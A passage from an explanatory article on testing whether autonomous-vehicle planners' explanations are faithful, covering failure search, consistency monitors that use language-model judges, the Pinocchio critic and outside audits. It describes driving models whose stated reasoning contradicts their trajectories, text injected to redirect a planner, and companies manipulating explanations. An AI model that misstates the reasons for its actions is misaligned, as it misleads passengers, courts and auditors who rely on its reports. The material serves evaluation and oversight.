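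"Responsibility" here does not mean fault. The method keeps the controller fixed and changes only the surroundings, so it can identify obstacles as causes but never a defect in the software. In a real crash, it might show that a car would not have hit a pedestrian if a parked van had been absent, even though a better car would have avoided the pedestrian with the van there. To show that a defect caused the crash, an expert would have to change the software instead. The tests also used fixed obstacles and assumed no randomness, so they avoided two of the main difficulties of replay.

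### Questioning the car that hit the van

An investigator could combine these methods to examine the invented motorway crash, in which a car hit a broken-down van after labelling it an overhead sign. If the planner is ordinary code, the investigator could use soid to change the label to "vehicle", let the distance range from 60 to 100 metres, and prove whether the planner would have braked in every case. If it would have, the planner was not at fault, and a correct label would have prevented the crash, because braking at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second takes 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

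soid could not explain the label itself, because it came from a neural network. The investigator could instead rerun the recorded approach up to the moment of the mistake, removing a different object from the images each time. The car would still be following its original path, so most of the problems with replay would not arise, although the edited images could still mislead the network. If the label changed to "vehicle" only when the reflective panel on the back of the van was gone, the insurer would know what to look for in other crashes.

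## Which tests show that a simple account hides bad behaviour?

A simple account hides bad behaviour if someone who believed it would not expect a failure that the car is prone to. A crash investigator already knows of one failure and looks for its cause, but a regulator who reads that "the car slows down for pedestrians" may know of none and has to look for situations where the statement is false.

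### Comparing situation by situation

The easiest test needs only recordings of the car's decisions. The tester sorts them by lighting, weather, type of road user and manoeuvre, then measures the account's fidelity in each group. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses two measures of how much fidelity varies between groups, which researchers developed to check whether explanations are less accurate for some groups of people. One is the largest difference between any group's fidelity and the average, and the other is the average difference between groups. The rule "it brakes for pedestrians" had a fidelity of 99.1 per cent overall but 60 per cent at night, so its largest difference from the average is 39 percentage points.

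In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), the accuracy of explanations of single decisions varied more across groups when the explanations used fewer features. Global surrogate models showed no such consistent pattern, but for some groups their accuracy differed from the average by as much as 13.5 per cent. The data did not come from driving, but if a simplified account of a vehicle's decisions left out the one feature that matters in rain, it could likewise be less accurate in those conditions.

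Sorting the recordings has limits because the groups quickly become small. Four kinds of lighting, four of weather, five of road user and six manoeuvres make 480 combinations, so 10,000 recordings leave an average of about 21 for each. If the account matches all 21, it could still be wrong in 13 per cent of such cases, because an account with that error rate would match all 21 about one time in 20. The tester should collect extra recordings for the combinations where failure would do the most harm.

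Harm should also affect the score. Suppose a tester counts an unexpected failure to brake 100 times as heavily as unexpected braking. The explanation "It brakes for pedestrians" gets 90 × 100 = 9,000 penalty points, for 80 failures at night and 10 by day. The warning that the car brakes by day but not at night gets 10 × 100 + 120 × 1 = 1,120, for the same 10 daytime failures and the 120 times the car does brake at night, although its plain fidelity is lower. The weights are a judgement, so the tester should fix them before seeing the results.

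Even when a surrogate is good, a high rate of agreement with the planner can hide many missed collisions. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a surrogate of SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, and compares the two on 5,119 recorded samples. SparseDrive's path led to a collision within three seconds in 1.60 per cent of samples, and the surrogate's in 1.52 per cent, but the surrogate collided in only 57 per cent of the samples in which SparseDrive did. Anyone using the surrogate to predict whether SparseDrive would collide would be right about 98.7 per cent of the time but miss about 35 of 82 collisions.

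The researchers wanted the surrogate to find dangerous scenes, not to explain the planner, and it finds them well. SparseDrive is 38 times as likely to collide in a sample where the surrogate collides as in an average sample.

### How many cases are enough?

If the account is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases contain no mismatch is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs

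*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. If a mismatch occurs in 0.8 per cent of cases, as the night failures to brake did, about 373 random cases are enough. If it occurs once in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. A failure that rare still matters, because a fleet that meets 50,000 pedestrians a day would have one about every 20 days.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive. A thousand recordings of one crossing on one afternoon provide much less evidence than a thousand from different places. A tester who finds one mismatch on an unlit street also needs more cases to tell whether the darkness, the rain or the pedestrian's black coat caused it.

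### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In each simulated run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the planner received slightly wrong information about that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never hit the other vehicle. Those runs took 26 hours, so 3 million would take one machine about four and a half years. The researchers paid $1.20 an hour for computing, so 3 million runs would cost about $47,000, which a company could afford for one manoeuvre but perhaps not for hundreds.

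Warner and colleagues then used two search methods:

- **Adaptive stress testing** uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose errors that cause a collision. The program earns more if the errors are ones that a real sensor is likely to make.
- **Diffusion-based failure sampling** generates many sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on those and repeats the process.

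After 1,000 training runs each, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 new runs, while diffusion sampling caused nine collisions in 300. But stress testing tended to find variations on one pattern, using errors much less likely to occur in reality, while diffusion sampling found more varied and more probable failures. In four of diffusion sampling's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

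One way to test a simple account is to run a search that is rewarded for finding cases in which the account is wrong and the result is harmful. If the account is "the truck makes room for vehicles that cut in", the search would look for runs in which the truck does not make room. These failures might also show how to correct the account. When Warner and colleagues grouped the collisions from stress testing, they found that errors in the other vehicle's position along the road mattered more than sideways errors. An accurate account might therefore add "unless it misjudges how far ahead they are".

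A search shows that a failure exists but not how often it happens, because the search is designed to pick dangerous cases. Subset simulation estimates the frequency by dividing a rare event into steps that are less rare. Suppose one run in ten brings two vehicles within 5 metres of each other, one in ten of those brings them within 4 metres, and so on through six steps that end in a collision. The collision rate is then (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs for each step, the estimate takes 6,000 runs instead of millions. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that professional testers of automated vehicles already use similar techniques but name the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

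The number of failures found can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the tool DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect how the car drove.

### Checking stated reasons against trajectories

A driving VLA writes a new account each time it plans a trajectory, so testers can compare the two. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 such pairs by running Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

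They first judged the text without looking at the trajectory. They called it reliable if the camera images supported what it said about the scene, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reason justified the manoeuvre. A third of the texts failed. Of those 50, 43 included a statement about the scene that the images did not support, such as naming a vehicle as the one ahead when it was in the next lane. The overall figure hides large differences between manoeuvres:

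| Stated manoeuvre | Reliable texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 61 of 75 | 81% |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 | 77% |
| Adjust speed to find a gap | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 | 38% |
| Yield | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Yu and colleagues then compared the 100 reliable texts with their trajectories. In 26 cases the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre, for example slowing down when the text said to stop. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27 per cent), compared with two of the 74 that matched their text (3 per cent). A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, though nine unsafe trajectories are too few for a precise estimate. The comparison also leaves out the unreliable texts, which accompanied 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories overall.

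Automating the comparison is difficult because the text describes lanes and other vehicles, while the trajectory is a list of positions. In one case, the text described the car nudging left around a rubbish bin, and the trajectory matched, going from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road bent right, the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading.

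Yu and colleagues' lane-aware monitor uses a detailed map to find the lane that the trajectory follows most closely, and measures the car's position relative to its centre. An AI model, called the judge, receives these measurements with the text and scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The researchers compared this with a judge that received only the raw positions, and with a simpler monitor that matched phrases to movements by fixed rules. They tried four judges:

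| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | Matching pairs wrongly flagged (of 74) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Judge with raw positions | 18 to 22 | 15 to 28 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Lane-aware | 21 to 23 | 4 to 22 | 0.65 to 0.82 |

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of mismatches found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

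The best judge, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.84, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.82. Most of the improvement came from no longer mistaking bends in the road for manoeuvres. Bends may also explain some of the mismatches in direction that Manalu and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5.

The monitor is much less precise as a safety alarm. With every judge, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would not have flagged them. Yu and colleagues also picked out 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, and five of those matched their text.

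Speed is another problem if the monitor has to intervene while the car is moving. Alpamayo-1.5 plans ten times a second, but one of the judges took 3.75 seconds for a typical verdict and another took 30. The only fast judge took about a tenth of a second and was the least accurate. An auditor who reviews recordings afterwards can wait for the slower, more accurate judges.

All these results depend on human labels, and one person labelled most of the pairs. The researchers also chose scenes for variety, so the rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

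A check that ignores the explanation can catch some unsafe plans even when the explanation matches the plan. *DriveReferee* (2026) describes software that tests whether a planned path leaves the drivable area or hits something. On 5,300 paths from scenes where the planner had failed a safety test, the software found 63 per cent of the departures from the drivable area and 79 per cent of the collisions that the benchmark's official evaluator identified. At least 93 per cent of its alarms of each kind were correct. But it cannot detect a false reason given for a safe plan. Comparing the text with the trajectory also doesn't show whether a hazard that the model recognises affects its plan, as *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out. That requires an intervention test.

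### Checking every step of the reasoning

A trajectory can match the stated manoeuvre even if the reasoning behind the manoeuvre makes no sense. To look for this failure, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the model's text had changed and whether each version fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often brought the trajectory closer to the recorded one even when the text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better reasoning.

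The researchers then built Pinocchio, a critic that checks five links in a planner's output:

1. Does the description of the scene match the camera image?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the chosen manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the trajectory carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the trajectory do what the justification says?

Suppose a planner describes an empty road but gives heavy traffic as its reason for slowing down, then chooses to slow down and does so. Comparing the chosen manoeuvre with the trajectory would reveal no problem, but the second check would fail.

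Pinocchio learned from judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. Foutter and colleagues used Pinocchio's scores as a reward when training a planner. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of that planner's outputs were consistent overall, compared with 57.5 per cent for a planner whose reward came from a model comparing the planner's reasoning with expert reasoning, and 43.4 per cent for a planner trained only to reduce trajectory error. The planner trained with Pinocchio had about 4 per cent more trajectory error than the planner trained only to reduce that error.

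The gain in consistency is probably real but hard to measure. Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and scored the final outputs, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. The planner trained on expert reasoning also did better on the first two checks, the ones that would catch invented objects and unsupported justifications.

Foutter and colleagues also used image-editing software to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Pinocchio's planner recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in both text and trajectory 7.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. With only 66 scenes, that is about five successes against three, a difference the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. All the planners failed in more than 90 per cent of scenes.

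Their sketch of a proof explains what consistency checks can establish. Imagine a planner in which every step depends only on the one before it, from image to description, justification, manoeuvre and trajectory. Let *R* be 1 if a link is consistent and 0 if it is not. The output passes only if

*R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅ = 1

If a planner derives each step from the one before, a perfect judge would find every link consistent. One inconsistent link therefore rules out this kind of faithfulness. But consistency doesn't prove it, because the text and the trajectory can also agree when the network derives each separately from the images.

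The argument that consistency is necessary also assumes that words affect the planner according to their ordinary meaning. ORION drove faster when Nguyen and colleagues injected text telling it to stop, so text can influence a trajectory even when the two contradict each other. A mismatch therefore proves that the text misdescribes the plan, which is reason enough for a passenger or a court to reject it as an explanation, but does not prove that the text had no effect. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that methods of this kind measure or encourage consistency but do not guarantee it.

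### What can an outsider check?

All these researchers could run the software they were testing, but a claimant, insurer or consumer group may have only the decisions and explanations that a company chooses to supply. Outsiders have good reason to check these explanations, because a company can manipulate them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that checking a local explanation can take an enormous amount of data. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule plus the region where it is supposed to hold. To check the rule, the auditor needs other decisions from the same region. If the region covers one case in 10,000, an auditor who wants 20 cases from it has to collect about 200,000 in total.

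More generally, if the smallest region covers a share λ of all cases, the number of cases an audit needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditing method can do much better than this for every possible model and explanation. They also describe a method that succeeds with about that many cases.

The regions can be extremely small when a decision depends on many measurements. In an artificial example with *d* measurements, the researchers show that a linear rule is either wrong in at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases. That is one case in 19,683 with 10 measurements, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20. A camera image contains far more than 20 pixels, and they expect explanations of image models to have the same problem, though they do not prove it. Their analysis does not cover SHAP, which does not specify a region.

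Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can run the driving software can create 20 similar cases in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur. An explanation that passes could still mislead in some other way, for instance by giving a true rule about daylight to someone who asked about a crash at night.

The auditor should also choose some tests without using the explanation. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies auditors who can check only a few of the factors behind a decision. Choosing those factors based on the explanation can reward leaving out an important one. Using a small part of the same budget for checks that ignore the explanation removes that incentive. The experiments used language models, but the advice carries over easily to cars. For example, if a manufacturer's account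 of a crash never mentions rain, the auditor should still test the car on some wet roads.

### Which test finds which failure?

Even an auditor with full access would need several tests, because each one misses failures that another can find.

| Test | Access needed | Failures found | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity by situation, weighted by harm | Recorded situations and decisions | Failures concentrated in a known condition, such as night | Conditions absent from the recordings; right predictions for the wrong reasons |
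| Random sampling | Many recordings, or software that the tester can run | Common mismatches | Most failures rarer than about 3 in the number of cases |
| Targeted scenario search | Running the software in a simulator | Rare, harmful failures | Kinds of failure outside the search; errors in the simulator |
| Lane-aware monitor | Stated reasoning, trajectory and detailed map | Trajectories that contradict the stated manoeuvre | Unsafe plans that match their text; false reasons |
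| Five-link check (Pinocchio) | Images, stated reasoning and trajectory | Invented objects; gaps in the reasoning | Consistent text that played no part in the decision |
| Geometric safety check | Trajectory, map and positions of objects | Many unsafe plans, whatever the text | False reasons for safe plans |
| Intervention test | Running the model with edited text or images | Text without influence; false causes | Failures in scenes that nobody edited |
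| Proof with soid, or replay | Exact software and an accurate log | Wrong decisions in altered versions of a crash | With soid, faults inside neural networks; with replay, cases that nobody ran |
| Outside audit of local explanations | Many decisions with their explanations | Rules that often fail across large regions | Rules that cover only a tiny share of cases |
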